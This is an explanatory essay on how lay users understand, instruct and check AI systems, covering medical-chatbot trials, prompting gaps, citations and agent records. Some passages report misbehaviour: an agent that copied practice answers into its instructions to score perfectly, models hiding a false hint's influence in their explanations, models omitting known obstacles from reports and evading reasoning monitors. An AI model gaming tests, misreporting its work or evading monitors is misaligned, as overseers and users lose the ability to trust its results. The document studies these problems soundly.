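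Demonstrations can mislead in a similar way, even when everything in them is real. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in 2024, it showed natural voice conversation and camera use, but many users could not yet get these features. In the study by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, the share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest increase on any theme they recorded. Users asked who would get the features, when, and on which subscription. Lay users need those details to know what they can currently do with a product.

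### What the public knows about AI's abilities

Misleading names would matter less if people already had an accurate idea of what AI can do. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

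The two groups' agreement about the present is encouraging and counts against the idea that the public is simply ignorant of AI, but both groups could be wrong. The groups also report different experiences. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the public said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. The difference may arise because the staff have different jobs, better tools or more skill in using them.

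The disagreement about the future also matters for controls, because people who expect slow progress have less reason to ask whether what they learned about a product last spring is still true. They may keep checking work that the system now does well, or fail to notice that it has started taking actions in their accounts.

For *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, and 44% thought the same of service and support. These judgements are about AI in general, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know whether the product they are using, on their plan and after its latest update, is good at the task they have given it.

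Awareness of AI's faults is also uneven. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about a fictional chatbot, each based on a type of failure from real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with developers' decisions about design and release, such as how a company collects and uses data. Silent updates also begin with a developer's decision and leave no obvious trace in any single answer, so lay users are unlikely to suspect one unless they are told.

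### Whether more notices would help

One objection is that people already ignore most notices, and adding more would make this worse. The Therac-25's routine stops and the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island support this objection. If a chatbot announced every adjustment, its users would soon start closing the announcements unread, including the one about drug doses.

Ferrario and Hatherley accept this and treat overload as itself a failure of transparency. They propose sending fewer notices, placing them where people make the decision, and varying the amount of detail by audience. Abraham and Bucknall likewise match the response to the kind of change. A large shift in a model's abilities would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in its behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a safety filter would go into a log. Regulators and developers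 could read all of this without patients receiving any extra messages.

This answers the objection to unlimited notices, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sets the threshold. A company that dislikes announcing changes could set it high or choose measurements that rarely change. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that companies may tune their systems to stay steady on the official tests while their behaviour changes in ways the tests don't measure. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders run secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

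Distrust of AI companies is another problem. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. The question was not about update notices, but the answers suggest that people might trust a warning more if someone outside the company had checked it.

Ferrario and Hatherley also want users to acknowledge important notices, so that there is a record of who knew what. That seems reasonable in a hospital, where staff have training and a professional duty to read them. For lay users, a click on "OK" is poor evidence of understanding, and it could shift blame onto them.

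Companies can also reduce the need for notices by changing less. Ferrario and Hatherley point to work on update compatibility, which constrains an update so that the system behaves as before where continuity matters. A model could improve at mathematics, for example, and still handle a request to delete files the same way.

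## Telling the system what is wanted

Someone who knows what a system can do still has to ask for it, and the request can fail even if the system makes no mistake. A person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get a competent toast, but it won't mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf, because the person left those details out.

The example comes from *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024), which analyses this gulf between a wish and a prompt. Norman's account of how people use machines includes a step in which the user forms an intention. Designers of older software could mostly take that step for granted, because someone who clicks "Bold" has already decided that the text should be bold. A language model removes most of the clicking, so most of the user's effort goes into forming the intention.

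### One request and three gaps

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps. Users face a capability gap when they don't know what the system could do with their task or how it should do it. They face an instruction gap when they don't know how to word the request. They face an intentionality gap when they have only a vague idea of what they want, so they cannot easily tell whether the result matches it.

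A short message about an upset stomach can fall into all three. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection because they weren't eating. Together with the vomiting, this could mean diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

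The capability gap is that this patient may not know a chatbot can conduct an interview as a doctor would, and so types a few words as if into a search engine. The instruction gap is that the patient leaves out the insulin, which seems unrelated to food poisoning. A course in writing prompts would not help much with this, because the patient lacks medical knowledge. Finally, the patient expects advice about an upset stomach, so a page of it looks like a complete answer.

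ChatGPT gave roughly that answer when Hua and colleagues sent it the message on July 9, 2026. It listed the usual symptoms of food poisoning, recommended small sips of water and bland food such as toast, and described warning signs that call for urgent care. The reply ended with four questions, and the third included whether the patient had any major medical conditions. This is reasonable general advice, but someone who feels ill may well stop reading before reaching the questions.

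Users can also start with a vague request and improve it after seeing the result. This often works, and may be enough for an ordinary toast. But Subramonyam and colleagues point to research showing that people fixate on the first solution they see and polish it instead of asking for something quite different. The patient with diabetes, for example, might ask which kind of toast is best.

### Early studies of prompting

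Soon after chatbots became popular, researchers noticed that plain language did not make them easy to use well. In 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people without AI expertise tried out prompts haphazardly and treated the model like a person. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites their study as evidence that natural language gives only an illusion of accessibility. Treating the model like a person is understandable. People don't expect to need to supply every detail at the start, because a friend who agreed to write the toast would ask who Taylor was.

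Professional designers struggled too. In *Promptor* (2023), one who worked without a prompt-writing aid often had to try several prompts before getting satisfactory results. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked a chatbot for help with unfamiliar software, and one thought it worked "same as a search engine". Only two broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. The participants had guidelines for writing prompts, but some called the guidelines unnecessary because it was faster to keep trying.

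Wording is less of an obstacle with later models. The models that Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 all recognised the possible emergency when a scripted patient wrote "i have sugar problem but skipped my shot". They still made occasional mistakes. When another scripted patient, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain, wrote "im foing to drink and sleep", one model took this to mean water and approved of small sips. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) also reports that slight rephrasing can still change a model's answer. Even a model that understands every word can lack a fact that the user never mentioned.

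### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a University of Oxford trial that measured how much is lost when lay users ask for medical help. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults to act as patients in ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema.

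Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, from a five-step scale running from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose an action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

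When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the participants using AI. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action, which matters more to a patient. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was. Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical questions.

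Poor communication only partly explains the wrong actions. The models chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases even when given the whole scenario, so a perfectly worded request would often have produced bad advice about where to go.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for conditions that appeared in the models' replies, so the trial shows fairly precisely where the losses in naming conditions occurred.

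| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the participant. At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned one, between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

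Some of the first loss came from facts participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

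The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding around the brain. The first participant's omission partly explains the difference, but the answer was still poor, because the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, which a stiff neck and sensitivity to light should suggest however the headache began.

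In another conversation, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Another model gave a participant in Britain part of a US telephone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a yes or no and make the model less likely to raise other possibilities. But one participant noticed that the model had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

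The models' suggestions help explain the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Choosing well required the medical knowledge they had come to the chatbot for, and people face the same difficulty when they check any expert answer.

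### Newer models and real patients

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether people using them would do any better.

Newer models seem to have improved at part of the task. Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients, each of whom started with a vague message and revealed the danger later. Without special instructions, the models asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in eight of their 12 first replies. When the patients revealed dangerous plans, such as massaging a swollen calf that might contain a blood clot, the models corrected them in eight of nine cases.

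However, nine of the 12 first replies also gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models instead began with emergency warnings. The models were least careful when the opening message sounded harmless, and lay users are most likely to send such a message when they don't realise that anything serious is wrong.

A script reveals the important facts whether or not the model asks for them. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated two cases with a simulated patient, played by another language model, who gave medical facts only when asked. Without special instructions, the diabetes came out before the point where the script revealed it in only one of three conversations. For the patient with the swollen calf, the long car journey came out every time. With four cases and one run of each, the study cannot show how often such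 failures happen. Simulated patients may also be easier to help than real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the share who named a relevant condition rose to 60.7%.

Another objection is that acting out a scenario differs from being ill. Real patients can answer questions that no script anticipated, and they have more at stake than the £2.25 that each participant earned. But pain and fear might make them write less or read only part of the reply. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

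Patients also use chatbots for more than deciding whether to see a doctor. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks. The patients used chatbots to weigh up treatment decisions, communicate with their doctors and understand medical jargon, as well as for company. The diaries describe the patients' experiences and cannot show whether the advice was right. But it is much easier to ask what a word in a diagnosis means than to write a request without knowing what is wrong, so the Oxford results probably shouldn't be applied to every medical use of a chatbot.

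### How scoring affects the failure rate

How researchers ask for and score answers can also change the apparent failure rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their test required the product to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department), and did not let it ask questions.

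Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of such a figure can come from the evaluation's format. (Triage means sorting patients by urgency.) In one asthma case they wrote, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when they could answer in their own words. When the same models had to choose a letter, one picked the emergency option four times, another six times and the third never.

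The researchers then tested six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own cases, and the effect went the other way. The 51.6% figure is based on four emergencies that the original study presented in many variations. The models underestimated the urgency of these four in 17% of responses when the original format was used. The rate was 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, but 21% when they had to answer the same messages by choosing a lettered option. All of the free-text responses counted as underestimates advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the judges had scored as "within 24–48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in March 2026 that natural wording restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that as a general claim after these results.

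Their criticism concerns models tested alone, and it does not invalidate the Oxford trial's results. The trial's figures for choosing an action have a similar weakness, because the trial counted a participant who chose the emergency department instead of an ambulance as just as wrong as one who stayed at home. But the control group was scored the same way, and this scoring did not affect the results for naming a relevant condition.

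About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model did not know, such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250", and left the patient to find it out. This is sensible if the patient can measure their glucose and report the number back. A test that allows only one reply cannot measure whether patients do this, and a patient who doesn't know what the number means may not try.

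### Letting the system ask

Doctors interview patients rather than expecting them to know which symptoms matter, and the interview provides much of the information needed for a diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the interview agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

A chatbot can ask questions too, and people seem to like this. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of a chatbot at Google with people who had real health questions. In the first test, eight of ten participants preferred a version that first asked questions for several turns over one that answered at once. One participant said this saved them from having to work out how much information to give.

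The next version put its questions inside long answers, and only one of ten participants directly answered any. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Users can therefore leave even the right questions unanswered when they are buried in a long reply. ChatGPT's reply to the vomiting patient had the same weakness, with its questions at the bottom of a long message.

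Sayres and colleagues then put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a panel beside it. In a blinded comparison, 130 people used both this system and an ordinary chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the new system asked specific questions in 88%. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the new system and 3.3 with the ordinary one. Participants found the new system more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference between the two for future use.

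This experiment measured what people thought of the conversations, so the advice may have been no more accurate. It also changed the layout and the chatbot's behaviour together, so it cannot separate their effects. Sayres and colleagues mention other research in which simply telling models to ask clarifying questions worsened their performance. Questions also have drawbacks for people who already know what they want. In an earlier round, some participants preferred the ordinary chatbot because they had a specific question and found its long answer comprehensive.

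### Putting expert practice into the prompt

A developer can also write the expert's method into the system so the user does not have to know it. Developers usually do this in the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see.

Hua and colleagues wrote such an instruction for their scripted patients. It told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, say plainly whether anything the patient planned to do was unsafe, recommend the right level of care, and finish with a short summary the patient could read to a doctor. It named no diseases. With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before asking questions, compared with nine without it. Ten of the 12 conversations with the instruction included a summary for the doctor, compared with none without it.

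But the instruction to ask questions first did not solve the problem of the missing insulin. The models followed it, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about existing medical conditions in its first reply. The diabetes did not come out before the scripted reveal in any of the three conversations with the simulated patient.

For facts as important as diabetes, pregnancy or recent surgery, a short form would probably be more reliable than an instruction, because program code can show every patient the same boxes. But most people would have to answer questions that don't concern them. Some services already offer both. In 2025, the public symptom checker Symptomate let visitors choose between a structured questionnaire and a chat, according to *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, which covered 116,890 completed sessions over 28 weeks.

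An instruction can also improve the advice itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone should see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level of urgency in 90% of cases, compared with 74% to 87% in the other formats. This was a single run, and the researchers warn that instructions can raise or lower accuracy.

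The largest of these tests with real patients was about preparing for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations that 802 US adults held in Google's health app. All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash through the same interface, and only the hidden instructions differed. The control version answered health questions, declined to diagnose or recommend treatment, and kept a summary. The guided version also collected background, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, and helped the patient build a prioritised list of questions.

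| | Control | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Conversations that doctors rated comprehensive at every step | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Conversations that doctors rated safe at every step | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The difference in safety was not statistically significant. Since the model was the same, the guided version's advantage must have come from how it organised the conversation. This is encouraging for lay users, who benefited without learning to write a better prompt or even knowing that the instructions existed.

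The study does not show whether the appointments went any better. Only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician, and about 70% in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared. No group prepared without AI, so the comparison cannot show that the guided chatbot works better than pen and paper. More than 40% of the conversations ended before the patient had finished preparing, and the doctors rated only finished ones. The guided version was weakest at collecting background, which was rated comprehensive in 74.6% of the conversations. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors', so feeling well prepared is weak evidence of having covered what matters.

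Hidden instructions also depend on the model that reads them, and Hua and colleagues warn that a model update may change their effects.

### Showing possible results

Questions and templates help users say what they want, but some users don't know what they want until they see it. An assistant asked for a toast could offer three short openings, one funny, one sentimental and one about golf. Choosing one is much easier than describing a tone from scratch, and the system can continue from the chosen opening.

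Subramonyam and colleagues note that ChatGPT's start page already showed example tasks, which gave users some idea of what the system could do but were often too general to help them plan their own requests. They also propose templates that change with the task and ask for missing details, such as the intended audience. These proposals rest mostly on research about how people write and solve problems. There is less evidence that examples improve lay users' requests than that questions do.

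Examples can also mislead. Sayres and colleagues cite research on apps that help people identify skin problems, in which users tended to anchor on the pictures the app showed them. This hardly matters for a toast, but a patient who sees three examples of harmless rashes may stop considering other possibilities. Examples are probably safest when the user is the one who decides what counts as good.

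In medicine, a draft of the patient's own account may be more useful than an example of an answer. One summary in Hua and colleagues' tests began with a blank for the patient's age, then mentioned diabetes, vomiting since the previous night and skipped insulin. A patient can check this kind of summary without medical training, because it contains only facts about their own life. Tan and colleagues' chatbots updated a summary after every message, so patients could see what the system had recorded and correct it before the appointment. A blank labelled "regular medicines" might also remind someone to mention their insulin.

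## Checking the system's work without expertise

A patient can check a chatbot's summary of their own symptoms, but checking its advice is harder. People usually ask for help because they lack knowledge of a subject and, like the participants in the Oxford trial, they need that knowledge to judge the help.

Some checks need no expertise. Anyone can see that a letter has the wrong name on it, or that a button in an app does nothing. The dangerous faults, such as a dose that is too high for a person with kidney disease, look normal to someone outside the field. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an output or action that is wrong.

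### Lay people and doctors rating the same answers

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 30 medical questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Ten lay people and five doctors then rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

The doctors saw clear differences between the models, but the lay raters liked all three about equally. The doctors gave ChatGPT the highest scores for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, and thought its answers the least likely to cause harm. The ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so anyone who judged quality by ease of reading would sometimes have preferred the worse answer. With Gemini, however, lay people put more trust in the answers that doctors considered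 more accurate.

This was a very small study. The ten lay raters were about 25 years old on average, nine lived in Europe, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. The doctors rated accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on each answer was. Nobody asked the lay raters whether the answers were accurate, so the study cannot show that they would have misjudged accuracy. The doctors also flagged an invented fact in only one of their 450 ratings, so the lay raters had little chance to be fooled by one. The results do suggest that a lay user may not notice when one chatbot gives better medical advice than another.

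### Doctors and convincing citations

Medical training helps people judge medical answers, but physicians can still accept wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with help from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

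With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The average doesn't show how much the results depended on the citations. The table covers the cases in which a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
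| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong but seemed to have a supporting source, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Without such a source, they did so in 2 of 25.

Trusting the citations was sensible. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Relying on citations helped physicians correct their own mistakes, but they were misled when a source only appeared to fit. The gap in accuracy is large, though the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may also have been more ambiguous.

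A better model would make fewer mistakes. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, an open model, in this experiment. When the researchers connected GPT-5 to the same search system, it answered 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly. But the remaining mistakes could be just as convincing, and users who rarely encounter mistakes have less reason to check for them.

Lay users see the same citations but have less knowledge to judge them with. They can at least open a source and check that it is about the right subject. That check would have caught the page about the "Sage and Thyme" mnemonic, which Copilot cited for advice on cooking. Checking whether a relevant source supports a particular claim is harder. The physicians thought that only 60.6% of CORA's individual citations supported the claims they were cited for.

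### Programs that seem to work

Users can try software at once, which they can't do with medical advice. Many people now make programs by describing what they want to a model, running the code it writes, and asking for changes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this "vibe coding" in early 2025. These users often don't read the code, according to *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and other sources.

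As with the TODO app, though, a test run checks only what the user can see. Trying out a booking app does not show whether a stranger could read the customer list, or what happens when two people book the same slot at once. A non-programmer may not know to ask these questions.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software this way. A third had no programming background, a third were novices and a third were professionals. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's middle rating.

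| Statement | No background | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code sometimes looks right but behaves wrongly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI code is often fragile or full of errors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I ask the AI again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

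Awareness of the risks was widespread. The groups did not differ significantly on the first three statements, but they did on the last two, which concern what people do when something goes wrong. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The only people who said they never checked it were those without a programming background.

Non-programmers claimed to test their code as carefully as professionals, but the two groups may mean different things by testing. Non-programmers might click through the app, while professionals might read the code. A self-report survey cannot show whether they do. The survey's statements were also general, so someone could agree that AI code is fragile without knowing where a security hole is likely to be.

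Practice seems to matter more than which group people belong to. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had coded, with and without AI, group no longer predicted how they checked their work. Each step up the survey's scale of time spent coding without AI was associated with about 15% higher odds of checking more often. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can learn to verify code. Among those without a programming background, 46% never coded without AI, so they were not getting the practice linked to more checking.

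Often this does little harm. Most of the non-programmers worked on hobbies or personal projects, and only 17% used AI to make software for real use at work. A bug in a private recipe collection may take its owner an evening to fix, but the same bug in a shop's payment page could put its customers at risk, and they never chose to rely on AI-written code and can't inspect it.

A general warning probably won't enable people without expertise to find errors in AI-generated code. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without formal training often failed to find such errors even after an explicit warning. Someone who already believes that the code may be wrong gains little from hearing it again. It would be more useful to tell them to log in as one customer and try to open another customer's order, because a non-programmer can do this and recognise a bad result. But the test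 has to come from someone with expertise or from a capable tool.

### Records of an agent's work

An agent may work for hours before the user sees a result. To make this work visible, products show plans, lists of steps and the model's reasoning. A plan describes what the agent is supposed to do, but it can become outdated as soon as the agent meets a problem. A list of steps records what the agent did, such as which files it opened or changed. If ordinary program code writes this list, it is fairly reliable, though it doesn't explain why the agent took each step. The displayed reasoning does give reasons, but the model writes them itself.

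The full record of an agent's work is often long and hard to read. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that displays each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. The user can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline, the files it has produced or a detailed technical log.

Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about what agents had done on two research tasks. Each person saw one task in each program, so nobody could reuse answers. The programs differed only in how they arranged the same kinds of information. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one participant's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that difference.

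The test had only eight participants, whom Zhao and colleagues describe as rather homogeneous, and AgentGUI is meant for researchers and developers. Participants mostly had to find facts, such as how long a step took or which file the agent wrote, and they were given guidance on where to look. A lay user could probably find facts faster in a well-arranged record too, but would still have to judge what those facts meant.

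The agents' own work in this study shows how hard that can be. One task was to write better instructions for a model that answers medical exam questions. An agent got a perfect score on the practice questions by copying their answers into the instructions, which the task did not allow. Those instructions scored only 42% on a sealed test. Another agent started to do the same but caught the problem and rewrote its work, which scored 40% on the practice questions and 45% on the sealed test. Someone comparing only the practice scores would have chosen the agent that cheated. The evidence was in the record, but a reader had to know why copied answers make a practice score worthless.

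Another model can do this reading for the user. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into requirements, looks for evidence that the agent has met them, and sends the agent back to work if it has not. In a trial where agents had to produce 15 files from a patient's records, one round of this raised one small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The gain was smaller for the weakest and strongest models. However, the score counted only whether the files existed, which is about the only thing a lay user could have checked alone. It is harder to check whether the files are correct, and a user who asks a second AI to do so must decide whether to trust that AI too.

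### Reasons that leave out the cause

People can judge an agent or a chatbot by reading its reasoning only if that reasoning reflects what led to the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. A language model generates its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the computation behind the answer. An explanation can therefore be sensible and medically correct but have little to do with why the model gave that answer.

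Afolabi and colleagues tested this by giving the same three models 100 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in US medical exams. To some prompts they added a false hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." ChatGPT followed the hint in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy had been around 90% and fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it about half the time. When an explanation left the hint out, a reader would have seen only medical reasons for an answer that the hint had largely determined.

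The researchers used a program to search for mentions of the hint, so they may have missed subtle ones. The hint was also unusually blunt, and newer models may behave differently. A patient who writes "I think it's only stress" gives the model a much weaker hint, but may well get a similar reply, one that lists clinical reasons to suspect stress without mentioning that the patient suggested it.

A second test gave less clear results. The models had to back each of their reasons with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted words, one reason at a time, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This could mean that most of the stated reasons played no part, or that the remaining text was enough to reach the same answer, since exam questions often contain several clues to one diagnosis. For example, one question describes a baby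 with repeated infections, pale skin and silver hair. A model that relied on the silver hair could still reach the right diagnosis after those words were removed. The result is consistent with unfaithful explanations but does not prove them, and the false hints are better evidence.

Agents also leave things out when they report on finished work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the models, refers to "known obstacles", so the models had not simply overlooked them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as their predecessor.

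Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add up a year of invoices, and the file for March won't open. If the agent totals the other eleven months without mentioning March, the result looks complete. An accountant might find the total suspiciously low, but could otherwise be misled just as easily, because the total doesn't show that a file failed to open. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce such omissions. A more dependable safeguard would be for program code to list the files the agent failed to open. The shop owner could understand this list without knowing any accounting.

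Reading the model's reasoning can also miss such problems. AI companies run monitors, programs that search a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading these monitors in some tests. A lay user who skims a short summary of the reasoning is unlikely to do better than a monitor that reads all of it.

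### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

Designers often respond to overreliance by having the system explain its answers. An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it contained an error that the reader could recognise, because the reader would then know to distrust the answer.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI explanations affected 162 people who said they had medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam and stated how confident they were. They then read an analysis written by one of eight models and could change their answer. They got 45.7% right before reading the analysis and 57.5% right afterwards. The initial score suggests that many of them were not experienced doctors.

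On average across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of cases. The rate ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small research model. These rates are low partly because they include every case, even those in which the participant started with a wrong answer or the AI was right. Among people who started with the right answer and then read an analysis that reached a wrong one, 10.3% changed to a wrong answer. The comparable figure for the physicians using CORA was 17 out of 48, or about 35%. The gap shows that overreliance can vary widely, but the two experiments used different people, questions and systems, so it doesn't show that citations are more misleading than explanations.

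In 5.6% of the cases where both the participant and the model had the right answer, the participant switched to a wrong one. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax needed nothing further because the patient could hear well, but changed the answer after reading that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. This was possible, but the explanation made it seem more important than it was.

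Cheng and colleagues call this rhetorical misalignment, meaning that the way a model presents information leads people to worse decisions than the information itself would support. They define it by comparing three average payoffs. *R*₀ is what people achieve alone, *R* is what they achieve after reading the AI's text, and *R** is what they would achieve by making the best possible use of the information in that text. The AI has helped if *R* is greater than *R*₀, but people still lose *R** − *R* because of how it presented the information. In an invented example, people decide well in 60 out of 100 cases alone and in 75 with the AI, but could have done so in 85. The AI's text has helped them make 15 more good decisions, but its presentation has kept them from making another 10.

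The experiment with people could not measure this loss directly because no group saw the AI's answer without the analysis. Some participants may have changed their minds because of the answer, not the wording. Their written reasons most often showed deference to the AI as a reliable or expert source, a pattern found in 58.9% of the cases the researchers classified. Cheng and colleagues did compare different wordings of the same information, but with language models in place of human decision-makers.

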